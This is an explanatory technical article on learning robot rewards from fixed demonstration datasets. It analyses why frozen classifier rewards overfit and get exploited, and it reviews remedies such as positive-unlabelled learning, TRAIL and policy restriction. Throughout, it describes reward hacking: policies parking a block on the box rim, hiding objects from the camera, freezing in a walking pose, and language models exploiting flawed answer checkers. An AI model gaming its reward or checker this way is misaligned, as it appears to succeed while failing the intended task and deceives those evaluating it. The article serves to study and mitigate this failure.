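# Learning rewards from a fixed set of demonstrations: why the learned reward overfits and is exploited

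## Rewards, demonstrations and fixed datasets

Learning a reward from demonstrations is a way to teach a machine, usually a robot, a task without specifying in code what counts as doing it. Engineers record an expert doing the task, fit a function that gives high scores to behaviour like the expert's, and then train a control program to score as highly as it can. The fitted function is the *learned reward*. It stands in for the *intended objective*, which is what the system's builders want the machine to achieve. If engineers fit the function to a fixed set of recordings and never revise it, training can produce behaviour that scores highly without completing the task. This is usually called *exploitation* of the reward, or reward hacking. Researchers have known about the problem for years but still disagree about which part of the procedure causes it.

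### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a system by rewarding what it does. For a robot arm that has to put a block in a box, the *state* is the situation at one moment: the angles of the arm's joints, the position of the block, and whether the gripper is closed. The robot often has only an observation, such as a camera image, which leaves out part of the state (a block behind the gripper, for instance). An *action* is a command to the motors for the next instant. A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. It is now nearly always a neural network, and it usually gives a probability for each possible action. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task, from start to finish, written s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on.

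The *reward* is a number attached to each step. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, worked with a simulated arm whose attempts last 400 steps, with a reward of 1 at every step where the task is solved and 0 at every other step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory. Under that scheme, a block that lands in the box after 100 steps and stays there earns a return of 300, and one that lands after 250 steps earns 150, so quick placement pays better even though nobody wrote a rule about speed. Many systems also multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor a little below 1, which makes late rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy π with the highest expected return:

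J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The expectation runs over the trajectories that π itself produces. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, write the probability of a trajectory τ as

p(τ) = d₀(s₀) Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where d₀ gives the chances of each starting state and T describes the physics of the environment. The policy enters this product at every step. A change of policy therefore changes which states come up, and with them the states on which the reward function has to return a sensible number. Most of the trouble with learned rewards starts here.

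### Why anyone learns a reward

In a simulator, the reward is easy to compute because the program already stores the position of the block. A real robot with a camera has no such record. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists what earlier groups installed to compute rewards on real robots: thermal cameras to track liquids, motion capture or computer vision to follow objects, and accelerometers to detect the state of a door. Each new task needs its own equipment or code. Having a person score every state is also impractical, because a single training run can pass through hundreds of thousands of states.

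*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the difficulty of specifying a reward has little to do with programming. For a robot that pushes an object to a target, a good reward fits in one line: the negative distance between object and target, minus a fifth of the distance between arm and object. Computing it requires the object's coordinates, which a robot outside the simulator usually lacks.

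For other tasks, a reward is hard to write because it must balance several goals. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng give the example of driving, where a programmer would have to state exactly how the things a good driver cares about trade off against one another. In *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) still call reward design a central bottleneck for robot manipulation. They observe that a reward tuned by hand for one task needs more engineering whenever the objects, the scene or the robot change.

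Hand-written rewards can also be exploited. Fu's group repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum-cleaning robot, rewarded for picking up dirt, dumps the dirt and picks it up again to earn more reward. Learning the reward avoids the work of writing it by hand but does not remove this risk.

### What to do with demonstrations

Here, *demonstrations* are recordings of an expert performing the task, without rewards. Laboratories often also have a larger set of recordings left over from other experiments, scripted programs or half-trained policies. The quality of these *unlabelled trajectories* is unknown, and they may include both random movements and successful attempts.

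*Behaviour cloning* needs no reward. It fits a policy that gives high probability to the expert's action in each demonstrated state. The method is simple and needs no time on the robot, but its errors compound. A policy that drifts a centimetre from the expert's path reaches states absent from the recordings, makes worse errors there, and drifts further. Levine and colleagues restate a theorem that quantifies this. If a cloned policy errs at rate ε on states like those in the recordings, the best possible guarantee on its mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε. If the expert can also supply correct actions for the states that the policy reaches, the guarantee improves to Hε. For a 400-step attempt and an error rate of one in a thousand, those terms are 160 and 0.4. They are worst cases, but the gap explains why people look for better methods than cloning. Cloning also makes poor use of unlabelled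 trajectories, since it copies the failures along with the rest.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the expert's behaviour and searches for a reward under which that behaviour is optimal. A reward can carry over to situations where a copied policy would not. If someone moves the box to the other side of the table, "block in box" is still the right thing to score, but the recorded arm movements are now wrong. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented methods for the problem and named its main difficulty *degeneracy*, meaning that a large set of rewards fits the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Any practical method therefore needs an extra rule for choosing among the candidates. Many methods are also slow because they run reinforcement learning in an inner loop, solving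 a whole control problem each time they adjust the candidate reward (Ho and Ermon, *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, 2016).

It takes less work to use *a classifier's score as the reward*. Engineers train a network to classify whether a state meets one condition, such as the block being in the box, and then reward the policy according to the network's confidence that it does. In Singh and colleagues' version, a person supplies example states marked as success or failure, and the reward for a state s is log p(success | s). A state that the classifier rates as 1% likely to be a success gets a reward of −4.6, one at 50% gets −0.7, and one at 99% gets almost 0. The score often rises smoothly as the arm nears its goal, so the policy can learn from it before the first success. By contrast, *PAKT* (2026), a system for assembly jobs such as peg insertion, uses a reward of 1 when the classifier's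 output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise.

A success classifier needs examples of failure to learn from, but these are scarce. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) describes large robot datasets as mostly successes and failures as expensive to collect on real hardware. One alternative is to use demonstrations as positive examples and unlabelled trajectories as negative ones, which requires no labels for individual states. A classifier trained to distinguish demonstrations from other behaviour is called a *discriminator*. Its score measures resemblance to the demonstrations, which is only a proxy for success.

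### Two meanings of "offline"

The word "offline" can describe either the reward or the policy, which causes much confusion in this literature. A *frozen reward* is learned from stored data and then kept fixed while the policy trains against it. In *offline reinforcement learning*, as Levine and colleagues use the term, the policy trains only on stored data, so the robot does not move until training is over. The two choices are independent, and Zhang and colleagues used the same frozen reward for policies that learned from recordings and for policies that learned by acting. But "offline" sometimes covers both choices. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, use "offline inverse reinforcement learning" for settings with no further access to the environment, which restricts both the reward and the policy.

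The alternative to a frozen reward is a *refitted reward*, which engineers retrain on the policy's current behaviour during policy training. Three methods combine frozen or refitted rewards with recordings or practice in different ways. Offline Reinforced Imitation Learning (ORIL), from Żołna and colleagues, learns both the reward and the policy from recordings. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a method for real robot arms that trains a success classifier beforehand and then lets the policy practise against it. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from Ho and Ermon, retrains a discriminator as the policy changes.

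| Reward | Policy training | Method | States the reward has to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | On stored data only | ORIL | Recorded states |
| Frozen | By acting in the environment | HIL-SERL | Whatever states the policy reaches |
| Refitted | By acting in the environment | GAIL | Whatever states the policy reaches, which also serve as new training data |

The table has no row for a refitted reward with offline policy training, because a policy that never acts produces no new behaviour to refit the reward on. ORIL does not fit its row exactly, because by default it updates the reward and the policy together. However, the policy's behaviour never enters the reward's training data, and Żołna and colleagues report similar performance when the reward is trained first.

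A policy is most likely to exploit a learned reward when the reward is frozen and the policy acts in the environment, but exploitation is not inevitable. HIL-SERL, for example, reached near-perfect success on almost all of its tasks, including work on a computer motherboard and a timing belt, after 1 to 2.5 hours of practice on the real robot. Luo and colleagues drew half of every training batch from stored human demonstrations, and an operator could take over the arm to correct it. Both measures probably kept the policy close to familiar states.

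A different Luo and Xu, with colleagues (2026), got a more troubling result in *CriticHack*. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle of three drawers, using rewards from Robometer, a general-purpose model that scores camera images against a written instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened a different drawer rose by 10.9. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of task completion instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error. Robometer is not a discriminator between demonstrations and unlabelled trajectories, so the experiment is evidence about frozen rewards in general and only indirectly about such discriminators. Language models are also usually trained with a frozen reward. In the procedure that Sun and van der Schaar describe, developers fit a reward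 model to human preferences, freeze it, and then train the language model on its own generated text.

### Overfitting, and leaving the data

People often say that a reward "overfits" when a policy exploits it, but the word covers two failures with different fixes. Strictly, a classifier *overfits* when it does well on its training examples and badly on new examples from the same source. For example, if the block-and-box classifier has memorised the images in a few dozen demonstrations, it gives a low score to a new recording of the same expert on the same table. Engineers can catch this by testing the classifier on recordings held back from training, and more recordings of the same kind will usually reduce it.

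The *data support* is the set of states and actions that occur in the dataset with non-zero probability, and errors in the learned reward are harder to catch outside it. Suppose that in every recording, good or bad, the block disappears from the camera's view only when it is inside the box. A learned reward that checks only whether the block is visible would then separate success from failure perfectly, even on the held-back recordings. But it would also give full reward to a policy that knocks the block off the table. Testing on more recordings from the same source would not expose the mistake, because none of them shows an empty table with the block on the floor.

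Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the examples seen in use come from the same distribution as the training examples. Levine and colleagues point out that offline reinforcement learning deliberately breaks this assumption, because a policy must act differently from the recordings to improve on them. They add that maximising return also contributes to the distribution shift. With a learned reward, this happens because training favours whatever scores highest, and the classifier's overestimates are among the highest scores. The favoured behaviour need not be new. In the drawer experiment, the initial policy already failed the task by opening the wrong drawer in 14.1% of attempts, and training against Robometer made this failure more common.

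Researchers disagree about what causes the problem and how to fix it. Some attribute it to how engineers train the classifier, and think they can fix it with the data they already have. Others expect the classifier to be wrong somewhere and would keep the policy within the data, where the scores are still meaningful. A third group argues that only the policy's own behaviour reveals the reward's errors, so engineers must keep correcting the reward as the policy changes. The most sceptical researchers argue that demonstrations are compatible with many objectives, so even a perfect fit to them doesn't determine which one the expert was pursuing.

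## How a fixed classifier fails when a policy is trained against it

ORIL's learned reward is simple enough to analyse on paper. Żołna and colleagues train a network R, which gives every state a score between 0 and 1, by minimising a cross-entropy loss:

L(R) = E_{s ∼ D_E}[ −log R(s) ] + E_{s ∼ D_U}[ −log(1 − R(s)) ]

D_E is the set of demonstrations and D_U the set of unlabelled trajectories. The first term is small when demonstration states score near 1, and the second when unlabelled states score near 0. Each term averages over its own dataset, so 200 demonstrations carry as much total weight as 7,800 unlabelled trajectories.

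To find the scores that minimise this loss, let p_E(s) be the share of demonstration states that are s, and p_U(s) the same share for the unlabelled data. The loss is then a sum over states:

L(R) = − Σₛ [ p_E(s) log R(s) + p_U(s) log(1 − R(s)) ]

If the network can set its score for one state without affecting any other, each term has its own minimum. The derivative of a term with respect to R(s) is −p_E(s)/R(s) + p_U(s)/(1 − R(s)), which is zero when

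R*(s) = p_E(s) / (p_E(s) + p_U(s))

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proves this for networks that distinguish real data from generated data, the setting from which GAIL takes its discriminator. R*(s) is the probability that s came from a demonstration when the two datasets are sampled equally often, and its formula has no term for success at the task.

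The score can still work as a reward. Suppose the recordings of the block-and-box task contain three kinds of frame:

| Frame | Share of demonstration frames | Share of unlabelled frames | Optimal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 60% | 0.25 |
| Approach | 30% | 35% | 0.46 |
| Goal | 50% | 5% | 0.91 |

Experts spend more time in finished states than other operators do, so the score rises towards the goal, and a policy earns more reward by moving the block to the box and leaving it there. R* is a mediocre classifier, though. With a threshold of 0.5, it correctly classifies 50% of the demonstration frames and 95% of the unlabelled ones, an average of 72.5%. No classifier restricted to these three kinds of frame can do better, because all three occur in both datasets.

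A reward of this kind can fail in four ways. Three distort the scores of recorded states, and the other concerns unrecorded states.

### Memorised demonstrations

Camera images almost never repeat pixel for pixel, so in the stored data each demonstration frame has p_U = 0 and each unlabelled frame has p_E = 0. The loss is therefore lowest when every demonstration frame scores 1 and every unlabelled frame scores 0. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) distinguishes this optimum for a finite dataset from the optimum for known densities. A network reaches scores like 0.25, 0.46 and 0.91 only if something prevents it from recognising individual frames.

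A classifier memorises demonstrations most easily when there are few of them. In the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated movement tasks, ORIL had between 1 and 53 demonstrations per task. Żołna and colleagues also simulated a fully overfitted classifier by giving every demonstration state a reward of 1 and every unlabelled state 0. On a block-sliding task, the resulting policy had an average return of 58, compared with 173 for a classifier with only general-purpose regularisation and 181 for cloning the demonstrations. The gap was much smaller on a banana-stacking task, at 208 against 232. These policies trained on recordings, so they had little opportunity to exploit the reward. They did worse because the reward carried less information about which recorded behaviour was good.

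A discriminator can fail to recognize demonstrations it was not trained on. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) recorded 25 extra demonstrations of a simulated arm lifting a block and scored them with a GAIL discriminator. The training demonstrations scored close to 1, but the new ones scored below 0.5, so the discriminator classified them as the robot's own attempts. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) found that the same gap grew gradually on another lifting task, as scores for held-back demonstrations fell during training. Both experiments used refitted rewards, so they do not show how large the gap would be with a fixed classifier.

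Memorisation can also make exploitation easier. If the classifier gives only 0.1 to an image of the block in the box that it wasn't trained on, the policy can earn more reward by reaching a state that scores 0.2 with the block outside the box.

### Successes that count as failures

The loss pushes the scores of successful unlabelled attempts towards 0, along with everything else in D_U. ORIL's robot datasets had many of these false negatives by design. Each successful episode had a one-in-sixteen chance of becoming a demonstration, so about fifteen successes stayed in the unlabelled data for each one chosen.

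A little algebra shows the effect on the optimum. Suppose a fraction α of the unlabelled frames come from attempts just like the expert's, and the rest from failures with distribution p_F. Then p_U = α p_E + (1 − α) p_F, and substituting this into the formula gives

R*(s) = 1 / ( 1 + α + (1 − α) p_F(s)/p_E(s) )

A state that the expert reaches but failures never do has p_F(s) = 0 and scores 1/(1 + α). With α = 0.1 this is 0.91, the goal's score in the table. Without false negatives it would be 1, and with α = 0.5 it would be 0.67. At the optimum, false negatives lower this score but do not change the ranking of states, because R* still falls as p_F/p_E rises.

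A trained network can do worse than that, because it can lower its loss further by finding differences between the expert's successes and everyone else's. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured the damage in BabyAI, a grid world where a program follows written instructions such as "go to the yellow key". Ordinary GAIL failed on all four levels they tried. They used the simulator's record of success to remove successful attempts (the false negatives) from the discriminator's negative examples, without showing that record to the policy. This cut the practice needed by at least a factor of ten. The harm to a frozen reward may be smaller, because the share of false negatives stays constant in a fixed dataset, whereas in GAIL it grows as the policy improves.

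A reward that misses successes can stall learning even when it seldom rewards failures. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy for a simulated arm against a frozen reward model that recognised only 70–80% of true successes and wrongly accepted 10–20% of failures. The policy's success rate stayed around its initial 50%. The reward model had learned from correct success labels, so its errors did not come from successes mislabelled as failures in its training data, but the policy still had some of its successes scored as failures.

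### Features that identify the recording

The formula rewards anything that is more common in demonstrations than in unlabelled frames, whether or not it relates to the task. Suppose the laboratory filmed 90% of its demonstration frames in morning light but only 10% of its unlabelled frames, and the rest in the evening, with the same percentages for start, approach and goal frames. A start frame in the morning now has an optimal score of 0.18/(0.18 + 0.06) = 0.75, while a goal frame in the evening has a score of 0.05/(0.05 + 0.045) = 0.53. A robot that does nothing in the morning therefore gets more reward per step than one that has finished the job in the evening.

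These are the correct values of R*, so the classifier has not overfitted in the strict sense. More recordings from the same laboratory would only make the estimates more precise. Held-out accuracy would even look better, because the light raises its maximum from 72.5% to about 90%. A camera that someone moved between recording sessions would have the same effect. So would any clue to the time step, if experts stop recording after 200 steps and other programs run for 400.

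In lifting experiments by Żołna and colleagues, irrelevant visual details were enough to make an improved version of GAIL perform worse. Its performance fell when they changed the colour of the gripper between the expert's recordings and the robot's practice. In another experiment, they left the robot's appearance alone and added two blocks unrelated to the task, and the average return dropped from about 165 to about 30, out of a possible 200. The discriminator had memorised the initial block positions in all 100 demonstrations. When the researchers started the robot's practice from those same positions, the discriminator could no longer use the layout to identify the expert, and performance improved a great deal.

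General-purpose regularisation cannot solve this. To reward lifting, the discriminator has to extract the red block's position from the image, and a network that can do so can also extract the positions of the other two blocks. The irrelevant cue may also be easier to learn, in which case stronger regularisation favours it.

Reward models outside imitation learning have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues tried to produce failure examples by editing the actions of successful attempts and generating video of the results. The reward model they trained on these videos learned to recognise the style of the edited clips, and its training loss quickly collapsed.

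A policy can exploit an irrelevant feature only if it can control that feature. A robot arm cannot change the time of day, so differences in daylight mainly make the reward less informative. But it could raise its reward by pushing spare blocks into the positions they had in the demonstrations.

### States that neither dataset contains

For a state that occurs in neither dataset, p_E and p_U are both zero, so the formula becomes 0/0. The state's term in the loss is zero whatever the network outputs. Goodfellow's group notes in the proof that the discriminator need not be defined outside the two data supports. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), which covers the same networks, includes an exercise on deriving the formula and identifying the assumptions it needs. One is that both densities are non-zero everywhere, which is never true of robot recordings.

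The network still outputs a score for a state that is in neither dataset. The score depends on the architecture, the initial weights and how closely the image resembles recorded ones. Suppose the block can balance on the rim of the box, where it looks in the camera image as if it were inside. Neither dataset contains this state, because no one, expert or otherwise, left the block there. The network scores it 0.97 because it looks like success.

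Two policies each make a 400-step attempt, with the score as the reward. Both take 100 steps to bring the block to the box and receive the same total reward during those steps. The first then puts the block inside and receives 300 × 0.91 = 273 over the remaining steps, while the second leaves it on the rim and receives 300 × 0.97 = 291. Training to maximize the learned return therefore favors leaving the block on the rim, even though the intended objective, which gives 1 for each step with the block in the box, would give the first policy 300 and the second 0.

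Some methods widen the gap by transforming the score. GAIL implementations often use −log(1 − R) as the reward, which is 2.4 for the goal and 3.5 for the rim, so the rim's advantage per step grows from 7% to 46%.

As with the block knocked off the table, the failure does not show up in held-out accuracy, which is 72.5% whether the classifier gives the rim a score of 0.97 or 0.01. The held-out loss does not change either.

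Xu and Denil filmed such failures in simulation. They trained reward models on states with correct reward labels from 50 or 200 trajectories per task, then trained policies against those models. A two-legged walker struck a walking pose and stood still. An arm that was supposed to lift a toy banana moved its gripper out of the camera's view, dropped the banana and still earned a high predicted reward. On a stacking task, the arm hid all the objects from the camera. The reward models' training data covered only some of the states the policy could reach, a weakness that discriminators trained to separate demonstrations from unlabelled trajectories also have.

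Fu and colleagues tested a setting closer to the worked example. They trained a classifier to distinguish successful states from states that a random policy visited, then froze it and used it as the reward. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. Its average final distance from the goal was 2.7 metres under one version of the training objective and 3.9 under another, so in the second case it ended up further away than it began. Policies that received a true success signal finished 1.6 and 1.0 metres away. A robot arm trained with a frozen classifier also failed to push an object to a target. Fu and colleagues report on their project page that the pushing policy maximised the classifier's log-probability "to its limit" without achieving the goal, which indicates that it exploited the reward rather than finding it too vague to learn from. In a simple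 maze, however, the same kind of classifier worked reasonably well.

On a real robot, Singh and colleagues had a 0% success rate with a fixed classifier on each of three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and putting a book on a shelf. They attribute such failures to states unlike those in the classifier's training data. We can't confirm this from the success rate alone, since a policy also fails when its reward gives it no useful guidance.

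### Why training finds the errors

Reinforcement learning tries variations of the current behaviour and makes the higher-scoring ones more frequent. A policy that usually puts the block in the box will sometimes leave it on the rim. Each time, the learned return is 291 instead of 273, and the next update makes that outcome slightly more likely. The error on the rim would matter little if the policy ended up there only by accident.

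The same process can also lead to good behaviour. In one real-robot task from Zhang and colleagues, the robot approached a bowl from the left in every demonstration, but the cloned policy very occasionally approached from the right. Some of those attempts succeeded and received a reward, and training made the right-hand approach the robot's regular method. If the reward model had mistakenly rewarded failed attempts, training would have reinforced them in the same way.

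A short calculation shows why rare errors are enough. Suppose the policy can reach 5,000 unseen states where the task is not done, and each has a 0.1% chance of scoring higher than the goal. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or 99.3%. The expected number of such states is five. Someone who checked 100 of the 5,000 at random would find no error nine times out of ten, but the policy is not a random sample, so the reward's worst overestimates matter more than its average error.

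The least realistic of the calculation's assumptions is independence, because networks give similar scores to similar images. If the 5,000 states formed 50 groups of 100, with a single score for each group, the probability would drop to 4.9%, but any error would cover 100 states and be easier to find by chance. Separately trained networks can also share errors. When Xu and Denil rewarded the walker with the lowest score from several models, its performance improved at first and then deteriorated.

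The argument also assumes that training finds the high-scoring state and that the policy can stay there. Return is a sum over steps, so a single frame at 0.97 adds less than 300 frames at 0.91. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of language models trained against automatic answer checkers, gives evidence on both conditions. When the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When it wrongly accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", the share levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a false positive that fired only half the time, because the advantage was too small. The review also summarises an experiment by Li in which the policy had to discover the checker's errors. Training collapsed in five of ten runs, so chance can decide whether a policy finds an error within its reach.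 Of the false positives, 88% were empty answers.

Exploitation can also begin after a long period of real improvement. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy in simulation against a frozen reward model fitted to 10,000 labelled attempts. Over roughly the first 300 updates, true success rose from about 55% to 70%, while the share of failures that the reward model accepted as successes rose from about 8% to 30%. True success then stopped improving and eventually fell, but the success rate according to the reward model stayed high, so the decline was not visible from the learned reward alone. A second run with a similar reward model ended after 200 updates and showed only improvement.

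### What each remedy can reach

The proposed remedies act on different parts of this process, and none of them deals with all four faults.

| Fault | Better training on the same data | Restricting the policy | Labelling the near-miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised demonstrations | Can reduce it | Leaves the scores unchanged | Little effect |
| False negatives | Can reduce them | Leaves the scores unchanged | No effect on the successes in the unlabelled data |
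| Irrelevant features | Can reduce them if engineers know which differences are irrelevant | Helps only if exploiting the feature requires unrecorded behaviour | Helps if the near-miss shares the misleading feature |
| Arbitrary scores outside the data | No direct control | Keeps the policy away from them | Corrects the labelled state |

Two ways to improve training are positive-unlabelled learning, which adjusts the loss for successes hidden in the unlabelled data, and TRAIL, which penalises the discriminator for telling the datasets apart by irrelevant features. In the worked example, removing the false negatives would raise the goal's optimal score from 0.91 to 1, above the rim's 0.97, so the policy might then put the block in the box. But retraining also changes the rim's score, and no term in the loss keeps that score low. Real networks also don't reach exactly 1, so which state scores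 higher would still depend on how the network extrapolates.

Restricting the policy makes the rim hard to reach but leaves its score at 0.97. Pessimism applies this idea by giving low value to actions that lead outside the data's support. In the calculation above, cutting the number of reachable unseen states from 5,000 to 50 lowers the probability of a harmful error from 99.3% to 4.9% without improving the classifier. The restriction does not correct a bad score inside the data, such as the 0.75 for doing nothing in morning light.

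Adding the rim to the training data as a failure lowers its optimal score from an arbitrary number to 0, because p_E stays at zero there while the density of negative examples becomes positive. Engineers can sometimes collect such labels in advance. Before freezing its classifier, *PAKT* recorded about 3,000 negative frames per task, including deliberate near-misses such as incomplete insertions and memory modules touching the wrong slot. This works only for mistakes someone thought to record. If five unseen states outscore the goal, labeling the rim corrects one of them, and the policy can still move to one of the other four.

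## The view that the classifier can be repaired with the data at hand

On one view, policies exploit learned rewards mainly because engineers train the classifier badly. They label hidden successes as failures, let the network memorise individual images, or let it rely on clues unrelated to the task. These faults all concern recorded behaviour, so better training on the same recordings should reduce them without new labels or robot time. ORIL is the fullest attempt at this. Żołna and colleagues used two general safeguards in every version of the learned reward, then added one of two specialised safeguards borrowed from methods that refit the reward during training.

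### From recordings to a policy

ORIL fits the classifier R to the demonstrations D_E and the unlabelled trajectories D_U, uses R to give every recorded frame a reward, and then trains a policy on the annotated recordings by offline reinforcement learning.

The third step uses *critic-regularised regression* (CRR), which trains two networks together. The first, the critic, estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward that follows if the robot takes action a in state s and obeys the current policy afterwards. For each recorded step, training moves Q(sₜ, aₜ) towards the target

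R(sₜ₊₁) + γ E_{a′ ∼ π}[ Q(sₜ₊₁, a′) ]

which is the classifier's score for the next frame plus the discounted value of what the policy would do there. The second network is the policy. In the simplest form of CRR, it minimises

L(π) = E_{(s,a) ∼ D_E ∪ D_U}[ −log π(a | s) · 1{ Q(s, a) > Q(s, a′) } ], with a′ drawn from π(· | s)

The factor 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the policy copies a recorded action only if the critic rates it above the policy's own proposal. Without this factor, the formula would be behaviour cloning on all the recordings. Suppose a recording shows the gripper holding the block above the box, and the next recorded action opens the gripper. If the critic values opening at 270 and the policy's proposal of moving left at 240, the policy learns to open the gripper. If the values are swapped, the frame has no effect on this update.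 The policy can therefore still learn from the useful parts of a failed attempt.

The learned reward affects the policy only by changing which recorded actions the critic selects for copying. A reward error does harm here when it makes a bad recorded action look better than the alternative.

### Augmentation and the split

Both general safeguards are meant to stop the classifier from memorising. The first is *data augmentation*. At each training step, the software randomly changes the brightness, contrast and saturation of the images, crops and rotates them, and adds noise, so the network rarely receives exactly the same image twice. Żołna and colleagues measured how much this helped in the earlier work on TRAIL, where the reward was refitted. On a block-lifting task with a maximum return of 200, an improved version of GAIL reached about 165 with augmentation and 115 without.

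As a second safeguard, ORIL trains the classifier on only half of the unlabelled trajectories but trains the policy on all of them. If the classifier memorises the label 0 for an unlabelled frame and then annotates that frame, the policy learns from the memorised label. In the insertion task, the split leaves about 3,900 trajectories that the classifier did not train on. It cannot have memorised their labels, so their scores depend on what their frames have in common with the training data.

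The split gives only partial protection, because the network still scores the other half of the unlabelled trajectories and all the demonstrations after training on them. A memorised score of 1 does little harm on a demonstration's final frames, but it also rewards the frames in which the expert has not yet done anything. Żołna and colleagues tried a few alternatives and found that the simple split was enough to prevent overconfident scores.

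### Successes hidden in the unlabelled data

*Positive-unlabelled learning* (PU learning) trains a classifier when someone has labelled some positive examples and left everything else unlabelled. Let η be the share of unlabelled data that comes from successful attempts, usually called the *class prior*. If the hidden successes look like the demonstrations, then p_U = η p_E + (1 − η) p_F, where p_F is the distribution of frames from failures. The ideal loss would compare successes with failures:

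η E_{s ∼ D_E}[ −log R(s) ] + (1 − η) E_{s ∼ D_F}[ −log(1 − R(s)) ]

Nobody has a labelled set of failures D_F, but rearranging the mixture formula gives an estimate of the second term:

(1 − η) E_{D_F}[ −log(1 − R) ] = E_{D_U}[ −log(1 − R) ] − η E_{D_E}[ −log(1 − R) ]

Substituting this into the ideal loss gives the PU objective:

L_PU(R) = η E_{D_E}[ −log R ] + E_{D_U}[ −log(1 − R) ] − η E_{D_E}[ −log(1 − R) ]

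The second term still treats every unlabelled frame as a failure. The third subtracts the part of that penalty that falls on hidden successes, using the demonstrations as a stand-in for them. If the network can set each state's score separately, the minimum is at

R*(s) = η p_E(s) / p_U(s)

With the correct η, this is the probability that an unlabelled frame of that kind comes from a successful attempt. In the block-and-box example, a tenth of the unlabelled frames came from successful attempts, so the correct η is 0.1.

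| Frame | Ordinary loss | PU loss, η = 0.1 | PU loss, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Approach | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Goal | 0.91 | 1 | Rises towards 1 without a minimum |

The order of the frames is the same in every column, because both formulas give higher scores to states with a higher ratio of p_E to p_U. But the gaps between the scores change, and this matters when rewards are summed over 400 steps. A robot that never leaves the start earns a total of 100 under the ordinary loss but 13 under the PU loss with the correct η.

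The last column shows what happens when η is too high. For the goal frame, the estimated density of failures is p_U − η p_E = 0.05 − 0.25, which is negative, so the loss keeps falling as the score approaches 1. This is harmless at the goal, but it also happens for any demonstration image that the network can recognise individually, since p_U is zero there, so the network can lower its loss indefinitely by memorising those images.

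Xu and Denil avoided this with a correction from earlier work on PU learning. The last two terms of L_PU estimate the loss on failures, which cannot be negative. Whenever the estimate falls below a small negative threshold, their algorithm takes a training step that pushes it back up. ORIL's published algorithm has no such correction and sets η to 0.5 throughout, so augmentation and the split presumably do much to prevent memorisation. It is also unclear whether 0.5 was a good value. Żołna and colleagues put the share of successful robot episodes at about 25%, but the numbers of demonstrations they drew, at a rate of one in sixteen successes, imply shares between 32% and 60%.

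Xu and Denil tested the corrected loss in GAIL, where the discriminator trains continually on the policy's new behaviour. The ordinary discriminator had overfitted on the lifting task. With the PU loss and η = 0.5, the discriminator classified all the training and held-out demonstrations as successes throughout, and gave known failures scores near zero. The policy performed nearly as well as the expert. The discriminator rated everything a failure when η was low and a success when it was high.

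The repair was incomplete on a harder task, stacking one block on another. The PU version peaked much higher than ordinary GAIL, but its performance eventually levelled off and declined. Xu and Denil suspect the changing data was responsible, because the share of successes grows while η stays fixed. They note that in the earlier work, the corrected loss effectively eliminated overfitting on a static dataset when η was right. This favours the view that stored data is enough. However, engineers still have to guess η, and the loss only encourages the network to label some proportion of the unlabelled frames as successes, so which frames get that label depends on the network's own tendencies.

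### Early frames that should look alike

PU learning does not address irrelevant clues. If the laboratory filmed most of its demonstrations in the morning, morning light still raises p_E relative to p_U, which raises the score. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (TRAIL) addresses such clues by using frames from the start of each recording, before either an expert or a random program has begun the task. A classifier that can tell the two apart in these frames must be relying on something irrelevant.

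ORIL's version collects the first ten frames of every demonstration into a set D_E⁰ and the first ten of every unlabelled trajectory into D_U⁰. The classifier then minimises

L(D_E, D_U) − 1{ mean R on D_E⁰ > mean R on D_U⁰ } · L(D_E⁰, D_U⁰)

where L is the ordinary classification loss. The second term is active only when early demonstration frames score higher on average than early unlabelled frames. Because of the minus sign, training then makes the classifier worse at separating the two sets. In the morning-light example, early demonstration frames would have an average score of 0.68 and early unlabelled frames 0.11. The penalty would switch on, and the network would have to stop using the light, at least in those frames.

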